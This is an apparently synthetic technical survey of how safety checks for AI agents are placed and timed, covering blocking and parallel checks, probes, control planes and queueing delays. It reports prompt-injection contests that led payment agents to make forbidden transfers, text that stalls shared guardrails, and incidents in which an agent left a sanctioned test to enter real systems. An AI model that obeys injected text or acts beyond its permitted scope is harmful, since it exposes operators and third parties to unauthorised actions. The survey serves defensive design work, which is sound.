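# Separating safety checks from AI agents: blocking, asynchronous and tiered designs

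## Where a safety check sits in an agent's work

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, a surrounding program runs that action through a tool such as a command line or a web browser, and the model reads the result and chooses again. A guardrail is a component outside the agent that judges the agent's inputs, proposed actions or outputs and returns a verdict, which in the simplest case is "allow" or "block". Agents already do work with very different stakes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzes millions of interactions with the company's models, mentions uses ranging from email triage to cyber espionage.

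Guardrails take time to reach a verdict. An agent that waits for each verdict runs more slowly and can stall if one never arrives, but an agent that doesn't wait may do damage before the verdict comes. Engineers have tried several ways of separating the check from the agent to avoid this tradeoff. How well each works depends a good deal on where in the agent's loop the check sits and how long it takes.

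### The loop and its checkpoints

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. It sends the prompt to the model, which generates a response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The response is either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the program runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final message. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the agent's main output is often the code it changed on the machine before it wrote that message.

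The trajectory is the full record of a run's instructions, actions and tool results, in order. It grows with every pass through the loop, so a guardrail that reads all of it has far more to read at the fortieth action than at the first.

Microsoft lets customers of Foundry, its platform for building agents, place controls at four points in this cycle:

- the user's input, before the model reads it;
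- the proposed tool call, before the program runs it;
- the tool's response, before it enters the prompt;
- the final output, before the user receives it.

A check on the input can refuse a plainly harmful request before the agent starts work on it. A check on the tool's response covers text from outside, which may carry instructions that neither the user nor the operator wrote. A check on the proposed tool call is the last chance to stop an action before it happens. A check on the final output can still keep a password out of a reply, but it comes too late to stop a file from being deleted. The choice of points is easy to get wrong. In Foundry, an agent's guardrail replaces the one on its underlying model, so an operator who sets controls only for input and output gets no scan of the tool calls in between. Microsoft has also published the Agent Control Specification, which has eight points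 because it adds the start and end of a session and the moments just before and after each call to the model. OpenAI's developer documentation recommends automatic guardrails for inputs, outputs and tool arguments, and a pause for approval by a person or a policy before side effects such as edits, cancellations and shell commands.

Developers disagree about which point is most important to check. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which presents a guardrail from the Chinese company Ant Group, argues for the user's query, because a block there prevents every later action. Its check on the agent's response is a backstop for risks that enter afterwards. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, provide evidence for both early and late checks. They attached six guardrails to the same simulated household robot, gave it harmful instructions in adversarial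 wording, and recorded how often each guardrail failed to intervene. One classifier intervened after 2 to 6% of the time an unguarded run needed when it checked the instruction, but after 30 to 88% when it checked the finished plan, because the robot had already done its planning. However, RoboSafe, which checked each action just before execution, missed the fewest harmful episodes, at 7%. Wang and colleagues credit its late position, where the concrete situation is known. That explanation is doubtful as it stands, because AgentSpec, a purely rule-based guardrail, checked at the same point and missed 80%. RoboSafe also used a language model to reason about each action, and the benchmark did not separate the effect of that reasoning from the effect of position.

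### Kinds of guardrail

A fixed rule compares an action with a condition that someone wrote in advance, such as no deletions outside the project folder or no network requests except to listed addresses. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) uses pattern matching to screen prompts in systems of several agents. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) checks each tool call against a graph of where its data came from. Such checks are predictable and add almost no overhead, but they cover only what the people who wrote them foresaw. For example, a rule can detect that a command deletes a folder, but not whether the user wanted it deleted.

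A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to sort texts into a few classes, so it can handle wordings that nobody listed. Llama Guard 3, a common choice, is a language model with 8 billion parameters. When *Safety Sentry* (2026) ran it beside an agent, the model wrote only three tokens per verdict, enough for "safe" or "unsafe". Classifiers of this kind give no reasons, and many judge one text at a time. SingGuard-NSFA deliberately excludes every risk that appears only across several steps, which keeps it fast and simple to run. As a result, by its developers' count, it covers 8 of the 17 threats that OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, lists for agents.

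A probe is a classifier, much smaller than a language model, that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing text, instead of the text itself. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) read activations from a middle layer of Google's Gemini model, and the paper claims they perform better than language models used as judges, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) points out that the serving model has to process the text anyway, so there is no second large model to run. However, a probe needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model from someone else usually lacks. *Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) adds that the probes that need the least compute read activations at a single position and cannot relate one part of a text to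 another, while designs that read every position lose much of the speed.

The slowest kind of check is a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, because generating the text takes time. It can weigh an action against the user's request and the steps that led up to it, and it leaves an explanation for a human reviewer. The guard in *Safety Sentry*, for example, decides whether to execute an action, refuse it or ask the user. It writes 78 tokens on average, including a reason and, where needed, a question.

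### Errors, delay and the critical path

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a check catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Neither means much alone, since a guardrail that blocks everything has perfect recall. RoboSafe came close to blocking everything, intercepting 91% of the safe household tasks. The robot completed 11% of the safe tasks with RoboSafe, compared with 65% with no guardrail. AgentSpec, which missed many harmful episodes, interrupted only 3% of the safe tasks.

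Many papers report precision, the share of flags that are correct, instead of the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that are flagged. Precision depends on how many of the test cases are harmful. The largest SingGuard-NSFA model, with reasoning enabled, has a precision of 86% and a recall of 98% on a test set that its developers adapted from five public agent-security datasets. Only about a third of those cases are harmless, and the published counts imply that the model flagged roughly a third of the harmless ones. The same calculation gives about 4% on the developers' own query benchmark. The false positive rate is the more useful measure for a working agent because nearly all of its actions are harmless. The chance of a false alarm also grows over a run. With a false positive rate of 1% and 40 independent checks, about one harmless run in three has at least one false alarm.

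Delay figures should also include more than an average, because an agent that waits for 40 independent checks in a row will almost certainly have at least one that falls in the slowest tenth. Half of all checks finish within the median delay, and nine in ten finish within the 90th percentile. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a classifier in commercial use, reports a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds and a 90th percentile of 57 to 61. The slowest checks take much longer with a reasoning guard. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the guard added 5.1 seconds to an agent's step on average and 24.17 seconds at worst. The longest delays usually occurred when the context was long and the guard had sent the agent back to revise its plan several times.

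A safety check lengthens an agent's run by its full duration if it is on the critical path, meaning the steps that must finish before the agent can go on. The agent doesn't have to wait for a check that runs off this path, but the check still uses computing power, and its verdict may come after the action has taken effect.

### Measured delays

The published timings span several orders of magnitude.

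| Kind of check | Delay | What the clock covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | about 0.24 ms | one call, on average | *Autonomous Topology Mutation* |
| Pure rules | 0.00 s | all checks in one household task | Wang and colleagues |
| Classifier | 45–57 ms | one text | *SingGuard-NSFA* |
| Single-call classifiers | 0.12–0.60 s | all checks in one household task | Wang and colleagues |
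| Reasoning guard | 1.57 s | one step of an agent | *Safety Sentry* |
| Reasoning guard | 3.6–7.2 s | one text | *SingGuard-NSFA* |
| Debate among several models | 9.72 s | all checks in one household task | Wang and colleagues |
| Reasoning over every action | 22.81 s | all checks in one household task | Wang and colleagues |

The table has no row for probes because the available measurements are in a different form. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found that reading activations from a 7-billion-parameter model added no measurable delay when it handled one request at a time and 0.067% when it handled eight together. These figures exclude the probe's own computation. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 small probe-type classifiers at once, and the model server kept 97 to 98% of its normal throughput.

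The table gives some times per task and others per text, so dividing RoboSafe's 22.81 seconds by SingGuard-NSFA's 0.05 would not show how much slower RoboSafe is. Wang and colleagues averaged over safe tasks, with GPT-4o as the robot's planner, and counted only the guardrail's own time, not the planner's or the simulator's. A classifier that reads the instruction runs once per task, while RoboSafe runs before every action, so the time per task depends on the number of checks as well as the length of each. SingGuard-NSFA's developers timed texts one at a time on one Nvidia A100 processor. In classification mode they timed one pass through the model plus a set of small classifiers on top, and in reasoning mode they timed the whole written analysis.

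Measured latency differs between studies even for the same model. *RealGuard* (2026) measured Llama Guard 3 at 29 milliseconds per verdict, while *Safety Sentry*, which ran it on an A40 processor, measured 150 milliseconds per agent step. The time added by reasoning varies more. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a tenfold increase, from 0.067 to 0.664 seconds, and for SingGuard-NSFA the increase is around a hundredfold. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) reports an increase of only 171%, or 35% when the reasoning is limited to one sentence, but these figures are averages over eight processors that handled many requests together. Such batching lowers the average time per request but does not necessarily give a single waiting agent its verdict sooner.

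The kind of guardrail doesn't guarantee its speed either. The classifier in *Parallax* (2026) had a median delay of 1.9 seconds, compared with a typical 10 to 50 milliseconds. Nearly all of the delay was start-up overhead in the surrounding software. By contrast, *RealGuard* replaces written reasoning with steps in the model's internal numbers and takes 57 milliseconds, while a comparable guard that writes out its reasoning takes 792.

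The ranking of checks by speed is more reliable than the individual timings. When a single team timed several kinds of check on the same equipment, rules were generally fastest and written reasoning slowest. For example, *Agent-Sentry*'s fixed checks added under 10 milliseconds to an entire run, while each call to its language-model judge took 1.2 seconds. The benefit of the extra time is less clear. On SingGuard-NSFA's query benchmark, the largest model caught 98.7% of harmful cases in classification mode and 98.6% with reasoning, though reasoning was better at naming the type of risk. The better argument for reasoning is that it may help judge actions whose meaning depends on the whole trajectory, but this benchmark doesn't test that because it contains only single texts.

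### A running example

A hypothetical example makes the drawbacks easier to compare. A coding agent takes 40 actions to repair a fault in a company's billing software. Each action takes the model 3 seconds to generate and the tool 1 second to run, so the run lasts 40 × (3 + 1) = 160 seconds without checks. Thirty-six of the actions read files, edit a private copy of the code or run tests, and mistakes in these are easy to reverse. The other four are hard to undo: the agent deletes a folder of old records, alters a shared database, publishes the new version and emails the affected customers. Two checks are available, a fast one that takes 0.05 seconds and a reasoning check that takes 4 seconds.

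If the operator puts the reasoning check before every action and makes the agent wait for the result, each action takes 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 seconds and the run takes 320 seconds. That is twice as long as without the check, because each check takes as long as a step of the work.

In real agents, a safety check can take less time than the agent's own step or more. In *Safety Sentry*, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 3.75 seconds per step by itself, and the reasoning guard added 1.57 seconds, or 42%. With checks, the agent in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* went from 1.88 seconds per step to 6.98, nearly four times as long. In the invented run, 144 of the 160 added seconds go to checking actions that the operator could have reversed.

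## What can be separated: authority, information, model and computing capacity

An operator who wants to save some of those 160 seconds can separate the check from the agent, but there are several kinds of separation. Separation in timing concerns whether the agent waits for the verdict. A check can also have its own authority, information, model or computing capacity, and each of these prevents a different failure.

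- A check has separate authority if the agent cannot skip or edit it, because a component outside the agent holds the credentials (passwords and access keys) and runs the tools. This prevents an action from going ahead without a verdict or against one.
- It has separate information if it does not read everything the agent reads. This prevents one misleading text from deceiving both.
- It has a separate model if it does not share the agent's weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. This prevents the agent and the check from having the same blind spots.
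- It has separate capacity if it runs on its own machines. This prevents other work from delaying the verdict.

Suppose the billing agent mistakes the company's shared database for a test copy. If the agent's own process holds the database password, it can change the database even if the check rejects the change. If the mistake came from an incorrect label in a configuration file and the check reads the same file, the check may approve the change for the same reason the agent proposed it. If the check runs on the same model as the agent, it may misread a correct file in the same way the agent did. If the machine that runs the check is busy with other agents, a correct verdict may arrive a minute late.

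### A probe as a test case

Few checks are separate in all four respects. A probe, for example, saves compute by reading activations that the agent's model has already computed, but it gives up most of the separation that other checks use extra compute to get.

A probe can have separate authority if the program around the model refuses tool calls when the probe's score is too high, and the agent cannot change that program. But the probe's information is not separate, because the activations it reads depend on everything in the agent's prompt, including any text that misled the agent. Its model is not separate either. If the agent's model does not represent the difference between a test copy and the real database, the probe cannot detect it. However, a model may represent an action as harmful and propose it anyway, and a probe trained on labelled examples can catch that case.

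The probe's computing capacity is only partly separate from the agent's. The probe runs on the agent's machine, so if that machine stalls, both stop. However, the probe writes no text and does about the same amount of work each time, so it can't hold up a queue the way a reasoning guard can. An operator could get a separate model by running the text through a second model and reading that model's activations, but most of the saving in computation would be lost because the second model would have to process the whole text.

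### Enforcement outside the agent

Instructions can set limits for an agent, but enforcing those limits requires separate controls. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, who runs the monitoring company Coralogix, cites an incident with Google's Gemini. The agent was supposed to stay inside a controlled security test, but a configuration error gave it internet access, and it entered three real systems before it recognized the mistake. Assaraf says the missing controls were network isolation, a list of permitted targets, limited credentials and an independent authorization check. Microsoft also recommends moving controls out of the agent's working environment, because an agent can bypass a control within its reach with a single tool call.

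*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the agent no credentials. In the prototype, which manages cloud servers, the agent cannot call the cloud provider. It can only submit a structured request containing an action, a target, parameters and a justification, for example to shut down a particular server because it has run out of memory. The system hides real addresses and account numbers from the model, so the target is also a temporary label.

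A control plane, the part of the system that decides what may run, then looks up the real server behind the label and fetches its current state. It tests the request against written policies, such as a ban on deleting production databases, and compares the justification with live measurements. For example, a request to shut down a server because of high processor use fails if the server is at 15% load. If the request passes both tests, the control plane creates credentials that expire when the action is complete, runs the action and adds a record to a tamper-evident log. If any step does not finish, the control plane refuses the request. This design depends on every change to the system going through the control plane, which He and Yu call closed execution. A forgotten password in a file that the agent can read would let the agent bypass the control plane.

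The median delay was 12.4 milliseconds and the 95th percentile was 21.7. In a test with 10,000 simulated requests, the control plane executed all 7,500 harmless ones and blocked all 2,500 unsafe ones. It blocked 2,325 of these by policy and 175 by comparing the justification with the measurements. He and Yu created the requests themselves, so the perfect score mainly shows that the control plane's checks covered the cases they had thought of.

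*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) leaves the tools with the agent's framework, the program that runs the loop, and adds a check before each call. The check relies on a signed file, the Open Agent Passport, which lists what an agent may do and within what limits, such as payments of up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a day. When the model requests a tool call, the framework pauses and sends the request to a policy engine. The engine checks that the passport is active, that it lists this kind of action and that a policy exists for the action. It then applies the policy's rules, typically three to eight comparisons such as whether the amount exceeds the limit. It denies the call if a rule is broken or if the passport or policy is missing. The engine doesn't use a language model, so the same request under the same passport and policy always gets the same decision.

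The Passport's median delay was 53 milliseconds over 1,000 requests, and 99% of them finished within 77 milliseconds. These figures cover processing time on the server and exclude network time. A version that ran on the agent's machine was slower, with a median of 174 milliseconds, because it had to launch a separate Python process. For the billing agent, 40 checks at 53 milliseconds each would add about 2 seconds to a 160-second run.

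The Passport separates authority less completely than He and Yu's design. It relies on the framework to call the check every time, and it covers only tool calls. Suppose the billing agent asks to run the tests and a test script alters the shared database by mistake. The Passport check allows the request because running tests is permitted, and it does not examine what the script does afterwards. The script would fail if only a control plane held the database password. Uchibeke also recommends running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach.

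The Passport identifies the agent making a request but not the person the agent is working for. This is another gap, because a shared agent may serve both an administrator and someone with read-only permission. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorization check that runs on a different machine from the agent and ties every message to the user who sent it.

Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops the Passport, tested it in a public contest where people tried to persuade a payment agent to make forbidden transfers. They succeeded in 74.6% of attempts under a permissive policy and in none of 879 under the strictest one. This comparison is weak evidence because the strictest policy allowed no payments at all.

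The follow-up, *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), is more informative. It replays 4,371 attempts from the contest against 14 models from eight companies, with and without the check. At the three policy levels that allowed payments to some recipients but not others, the models paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in none of 69,297 runs with it. A payment succeeded in 25,370 of the runs with the check, so it wasn't simply blocking everything. The runs came from only 790 contest sessions, so the data are still compatible with forbidden payments in up to about 0.38% (3/790) of sessions. Every request came from someone attacking the system, so the false positive rate on ordinary payments is unknown.

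### What fixed rules cannot judge

Whether an action is harmful often depends on circumstances that no rule covers. A policy can allow the billing agent to email the affected customers, but it can't determine whether the message describes the fault correctly. Uchibeke acknowledges that the Passport does not cover permitted actions with unintended side effects. The Passport also judges each call by itself, so several small payments can pass even if nobody would have approved the total. In *APort Vault*, a permitted payment shows that the money went to an approved recipient, but not that the person asking was entitled to request it.

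A fixed rule can still use current facts. He and Yu's control plane reads the live state of the servers. By comparing each request's justification with measurements, it caught 175 unsafe requests that broke no policy. This check uses some context without a language model, but it only detects false reasons. It would let an agent shut down an important server for a true but insufficient reason.

The better reply is that rules need only set outer limits, which hold whatever the agent concludes. The operator can leave the remaining judgement to a slower check or a person. Assaraf sorts actions by what they can change. The agent may read data within an approved scope without asking, reversible changes get tighter checks, and irreversible ones need human approval. In his experience, requiring approval for every action on a live system made agents nearly useless during incidents. This reply accepts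 much of the objection, since it limits fixed rules to conditions that someone can state in advance, such as an amount, a recipient or a folder. For those conditions, fixed rules are hard to improve on, because no wording in the agent's prompt changes the verdict.

### Different information and a different model

A check that has to judge context needs to read more than an amount and a recipient, and what it reads may mislead it too. XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, gives its checking model the proposed action but not the agent's justification for it. An agent may wrongly conclude that a live system is part of an exercise, as Anthropic's Opus 4.7 did. If the check never reads the agent's explanation, the agent can't pass the mistake on that way. (Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also withholds part of the trajectory from its classifier.)

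He and Yu chose the opposite approach. Their control plane reads the justification and checks it against measurements that the agent did not supply. This works where measurements exist, such as server load, but it would not help much with a claim that a customer had asked for a refund by telephone.

A check without access to the user's request may block exactly what the user asked for. The agent's own arguments for an action are probably the safest information to withhold, because they add little to the request and the action themselves and repeat the agent's mistakes.

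*APort Vault* gives an extreme example of this benefit. One cluster of 103 attempts misled seven of the 14 models about what had already been verified, and accounted for 112 of the 140 forbidden payments. None of these attempts got past the Passport check, which compares the recipient with a list and does not read the conversation.

The case for using a separate model as the check depends on whether different models make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful action once in 100 actions and the check misses one harmful action in ten. Harm then gets through once in 1,000 actions, but only if the check catches this agent's mistakes as often as it catches harmful actions in general. If the check shares the agent's weights and misses half of the agent's mistakes, harm gets through once in 200 actions.

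The replays offer some evidence that models fail differently. When Uchibeke replayed 2,809 attempts with every message the attacker had sent, 73 led at least one model to make a forbidden payment. Thirty-three of those worked on only one model, and none worked on more than five of the 14. However, the models were acting as the agent rather than the safety check, and the 140 forbidden payments came from only 24 sessions, including 67 from one session. At one policy level, all 14 models requested a payment in 809 of 1,293 attempts. Those payments went to an approved recipient, so they don't count as shared failures, but they suggest that models from different companies can respond very similarly to the same text.

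A different model can also be a worse judge. Uchibeke used two models from outside the group of 14 to judge from the transcripts what had happened. xAI's Grok 4.6 identified 99.1% of the transfers that the system's records confirmed, and Mistral Medium 3.5 identified 64.4%. The two judges also used 47.4% of all the tokens in the experiment, nearly as many as the agents they judged.

### Many agents, one queue

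Sharing a guardrail among agents makes economic sense. If the billing agent runs the fast check before every action, the check takes 0.05 seconds out of every 4.05, so a machine that serves only this agent is idle almost 99% of the time. But when agents share a machine, one long check makes the others wait. *From Shield to Target* (2026) found that text an agent reads can greatly lengthen a reasoning guardrail's check and delay other agents that share the guardrail.

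How long a check takes depends mostly on how much the guardrail writes. *A Queueing Theoretic Perspective on Low-Latency LLM Inference with Variable Token Length* (Yang, Jiao and Xu, 2024) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia A100 processor took 2.91 seconds to write 128 tokens and 23.47 seconds to write 1,024. With the output fixed at 512 tokens, lengthening the input from 64 to 512 tokens raised the time only from 12.18 to 13.19 seconds.

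For one machine that handles one check at a time, queueing theory gives the average time a check waits before it starts:

mean wait = λE[S²] / (2(1 − ρ)), where ρ = λE[S]

Here λ is the average number of checks that arrive per second, S is the time one check takes, E stands for the average, and ρ is the share of the time that the machine is busy. A new check first waits for the check in progress to finish, which takes λE[S²]/2 seconds on average, counting zero when the machine is idle. It also waits for everything ahead of it in the queue, which adds ρW on average, where W is the mean wait. Solving W = λE[S²]/2 + ρW for W gives the formula. S is squared because a new check is more likely to arrive during a long check, and then has longer to wait for it to finish.

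Suppose one check arrives every 2 seconds on average and each takes 0.5 seconds. The machine is busy 25% of the time and the mean wait is 0.08 seconds. If 1% of the checks instead take 60 seconds, the average checking time rises only to 1.1 seconds and the machine is still idle 45% of the time, but the mean squared checking time, E[S²], rises from 0.25 to about 36. The mean wait becomes about 20 seconds, even for agents whose own checks take half a second. If slightly more than 2.5% of the checks took 60 seconds, the queue would grow without limit.

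Cutting off the long checks at 5 seconds reduces the mean wait to 0.17 seconds, but the operator then needs a rule for actions that have no verdict. Yang and colleagues similarly conclude that, for language models in general, a limit on output length that affects a very small share of requests can greatly reduce the average wait.

Real systems only partly meet the formula's assumptions. *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers* (Ozbas and Bastopcu, 2026) applies the formula to a single model server with a fixed reasoning budget for each type of question. It assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate (a Poisson process), that the server handles them one at a time in order of arrival, and that ρ is below 1. The time each check takes must also be independent of how long other checks take and of when it arrives. Agents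 that send several checks at once produce bursts, which lengthen the wait. Many servers also process requests in batches. This raises their capacity but doesn't stop long requests from delaying others, because in the simpler forms of batching that Yang and colleagues analyze, every request in a batch waits for the longest one.

The formula also assumes that new checks keep arriving however long the queue gets, but an agent that waits for its verdict sends no new ones in the meantime. Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter, in *Open Versus Closed*, compared the two situations on web servers and databases. At the same load, response times could be ten or more times longer when requests arrived regardless of the queue than when each user waited for an answer before sending another request. Variation in job length also affected response times much less when users waited.

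The difference is large for a small group of agents. If two copies of the billing agent share one machine, wait for every verdict and each do 4 seconds of work between checks, together they send roughly one check every 2.3 seconds. While one agent's 60-second check is running, the other can submit only one check, which waits a little under 60 seconds. Since 1% of the checks are long, the mean wait is about 0.6 seconds rather than 20. The 20-second figure is a better guide for agents that keep working and sending checks while earlier verdicts are pending.

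### Reserved capacity, separate queues and limits

A cut-off needs no extra machines, but it leaves some actions without a verdict. An operator can instead pay for spare capacity to finish the long checks. To compare the options, suppose the checks in the example come from ten customers, each sending one every 20 seconds, and that one customer sends all the 60-second checks. The formula then gives these approximate results.

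| Arrangement | Machines | Mean wait before a check starts | Idle time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared queue, no long checks | 1 | 0.08 s | 75% |
| Shared queue, 1% of checks take 60 s | 1 | 20 s | 45% |
| Shared queue, cut-off at 5 s | 1 | 0.17 s | 73% |
| Checks move to a second machine after 5 s | 2 | 0.17 s, plus 13 s for long checks | 73% and 70% |
| One machine per customer | 10 | 0.006 s for nine customers, 13 s for the tenth | 97.5% and 68% |

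Reserved capacity gives the strongest protection. With a machine for each customer, long checks delay only the customer who sent them, but the operator runs ten machines for work that would keep one machine busy 55% of the time. A cheaper option is to reserve one machine for actions that are hard to undo. These make up a tenth of the billing agent's actions, so if their checks take 0.5 seconds, the reserved machine would be idle 97.5% of the time.

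A separate queue for long checks requires only one additional machine. Nobody knows in advance which checks will run long, so in the table every check starts in the main queue, and any still running after 5 seconds is restarted on the second machine. The customer with the long checks loses those 5 seconds and waits behind other long checks, while everyone else waits about as long as with a cut-off.

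Per-customer limits need no additional machine, but they leave part of the existing one unused. Each of the ten customers in the example normally needs 1.5 seconds of checking a minute. If the operator allows each of them 3 seconds, together they can use at most 30 seconds a minute, so the machine is idle at least half the time. A customer who reaches the limit has to wait even when the machine is free. The operator also has to combine the limit with a cut-off, because a single 60-second check would otherwise hold up the queue for a full minute before the limit had any effect. Raising the allowance to 6 seconds would let customers use more of the machine's capacity, but if all ten used their full allowance, the machine would be busy all the time and the queue would keep growing.

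## Checks the agent must wait for, before or during the action

More machines can shorten a queue, but the check itself still takes time. If an agent may not affect anything without a verdict, it has to wait, and the length of the wait depends on what the operator holds back. A blocking check keeps the tool from running until the verdict arrives. A parallel check lets the tool run immediately in a place where its effects can't spread, such as a sandbox, and holds back only those effects until the verdict arrives.

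### Time per action

Let g be the time the model takes to generate an action, c the time the check takes and t the time the tool takes. The time per action is then:

blocking check: g + c + t

parallel check: g + max(c, t)

The parallel check saves the shorter of c and t. For the billing agent with the reasoning check, g is 3 seconds, c is 4 and t is 1, so an action takes 8 seconds with a blocking check and 7 with a parallel one. Over 40 actions, that is 320 seconds compared with 280. The saving is small because the tool is quick. If the tool were a test suite that ran for 30 seconds, the check would finish first and add no delay. These figures leave out the time to set up the sandbox and copy approved results out of it.

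The agent could also generate its next action from the sandboxed result while the previous check is still running. The reasoning check and each step of the billing agent's work take 4 seconds each, so the checks would keep up with the agent. The run would take 163 seconds if every action could stay in the sandbox until the end. However, if a check rejected an action, more work would be wasted, and the sandbox would have to return to its state before that action.

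### What can overlap

No check can fully assess an action until the model has finished generating it. The model writes a command token by token, and the part that determines whether it is safe may come last. For example, a command to delete a folder starts the same way whether the folder contains temporary files or the company's records. In the meantime, a guardrail can process the user's request and the earlier steps.

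User inputs and tool results exist before the model starts writing its next action, so the program around the model can check them while the model writes. If the reasoning check takes 4 seconds to read a tool result and the billing agent spends 3 of those seconds generating its next action, the check adds 1 second of delay. The program still has to hold the action until the check finishes, because the model wrote it after reading unchecked text. If the tool result fails the check, the program discards both the result and the action.

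An agent can also do other work while an approval is pending. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes a design for company software in which the system saves the complete tool call and notifies the agent that the call needs confirmation. The agent can then work on other tasks, and the system resumes the saved call once someone approves it. This helps only if the agent has work that doesn't depend on the pending action. The billing agent, for example, shouldn't tell customers that the fault is fixed while waiting for permission to publish the repair.

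### Parallel and blocking checks in OpenAI's toolkit

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers run input guardrails, which check the user's initial message, in either parallel or blocking mode. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the default is parallel mode, which starts the guardrail and the agent at the same time. This minimizes delay, but if the guardrail rejects the request, the agent may already have used tokens, which cost money, and run tools. In blocking mode, the model doesn't start until the request passes, so the developer pays only for the check if the request is rejected. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking mode when starting the agent would be too expensive or risky, and parallel mode when low delay matters more than avoiding wasted work.

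OpenAI uses "parallel" in a looser sense than the one above. Its default mode stops the run when the guardrail flags a problem, but it doesn't hold back the effects of tools that have already run, so for those tools the check is asynchronous. If the reasoning check took 4 seconds to assess the request to the billing agent, the agent would finish its first action just as the result arrived, and it would get further with a slower check.

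Parallel mode saves at most the time of one check per run, because the guardrail reads the initial message only once. A chatbot that needs 3 seconds to write a reply would answer after 4 seconds in parallel mode and 7 in blocking mode, which users would notice. The billing agent would take 160 seconds in parallel mode and 164 in blocking mode. Blocking mode is therefore probably the better choice for an agent that works for minutes and has powerful tools, even though it isn't the default.

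Later actions need checks of their own. The SDK has tool guardrails that run before and after each tool call and can reject it with a message to the model. They cover only the function tools that developers define, not the built-in tools for running shell commands, controlling a computer and patching files, or the tools that OpenAI hosts. This is a serious gap for a coding agent, which would probably delete a folder with a shell command.

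For sensitive calls, the SDK can instead pause the run, record the pending call and return a saved state. The application can store that state during a long review and resume the same run from it after a person or a policy has decided.

### Which actions to hold

If only h of the n actions in a run wait for a blocking check, the run takes n(g + t) + hc. For the billing agent, that is 160 + 4h seconds. Holding only the four actions that are hard to undo gives 176 seconds, compared with 320 when the agent waits before every action. Running the fast check before the 36 actions that don't wait for the blocking check would add 1.8 seconds.

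This saving depends on sorting the actions correctly. Sorting by tool is unreliable because the same shell tool can list files or delete them. Letting the agent label its own actions is worse, because an agent that mistakes the shared database for a test copy would also label a change to it as easy to reverse. The operator can sort more reliably by what an action can change, as Assaraf does. Running tests is easy to reverse only if the tests have no access to the shared database.

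The operator also has to know which effects the system can delay until they have been checked. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes systems that let a change be inspected before it becomes permanent from systems that don't. A database can keep a group of changes in an open transaction, then apply or cancel them together. A publishing service may offer drafts, and a program can prepare a new version of a file before replacing the old one. Many remote services offer nothing comparable, so a program can only check the request before sending it and look at the result afterwards.

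The billing agent's database change could wait in a transaction, and its new software version could wait as a draft. The agent could delete the old records from a copy of the storage that later replaces the original. The email needs a blocking check because nobody can hold it back once it is sent. Running the other three checks in parallel would shorten the run from 176 seconds to 173, which is hardly worth the engineering work.

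A better reason to hold effects is that the check can then examine what the action did. Zhang and colleagues built EffectMatch, which runs a database command in an open transaction and records every change, including any not specified in the command. It makes the changes permanent only if they match a list that the application approved in advance. In their example, the application approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid", but a trigger, an automatic rule in the database, also inserts a notification. The command reports success, but EffectMatch cancels both changes because the application hadn't approved the notification.

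Zhang and colleagues tested this on three public database tasks. They planted triggers that caused an extra change, a missing row or a wrong value without altering the command. EffectMatch stopped all 27 of these runs. AgentSpec, the rule-based guardrail from the household robot test, stopped none of them, although it caught all nine unapproved changes that were visible in the command. The results show that a check on the command alone can miss changes that a check on the effects catches. They don't measure how often hidden changes occur in practice, because the researchers created the faults themselves.

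Checking effects also has drawbacks. The comparison can't start until the tool has finished, so the time per action is g + t + c, the same as with a blocking check. EffectMatch also locks the database tables it watches until it applies or cancels the changes. If the operator added a 4-second reasoning check while the tables were locked, other users of the billing database might have to wait too. Someone also has to specify the permitted changes in advance, which is realistic for an invoice but not for a software repair whose content is unknown until the agent writes it.

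*Cordon* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the same idea to a whole task. The system keeps local changes reversible and holds outgoing effects until it has validated the combined sequence. Chen and colleagues report that this exposed multi-step violations that existing defenses had missed, with modest added delay. If the billing agent could hold everything until the end, a single 4-second check would bring the run to 164 seconds. But agents often need an action to take effect before they can continue. For example, the billing agent can't confirm that the published version works while it is still a draft.

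### Checking only the final reply

AgentDoG 1.5, a guardrail from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, also checks the run at its end, but it holds back only the agent's final reply. In *AgentDoG 1.5*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that works with files, websites and other tools. A program between the agent and the user copies each event to the guardrail's record while the agent works normally. When the agent has drafted its reply, the guardrail reads the record of the whole run and releases or blocks the reply.

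Liu and colleagues give two practical reasons for this choice. Checking every tool call would noticeably slow long tasks. Agent frameworks also differ in where they let developers insert a check, but the common ones all allow one just before the final reply. Checking late also helps accuracy, because the guardrail can detect risks that only become apparent over several steps.

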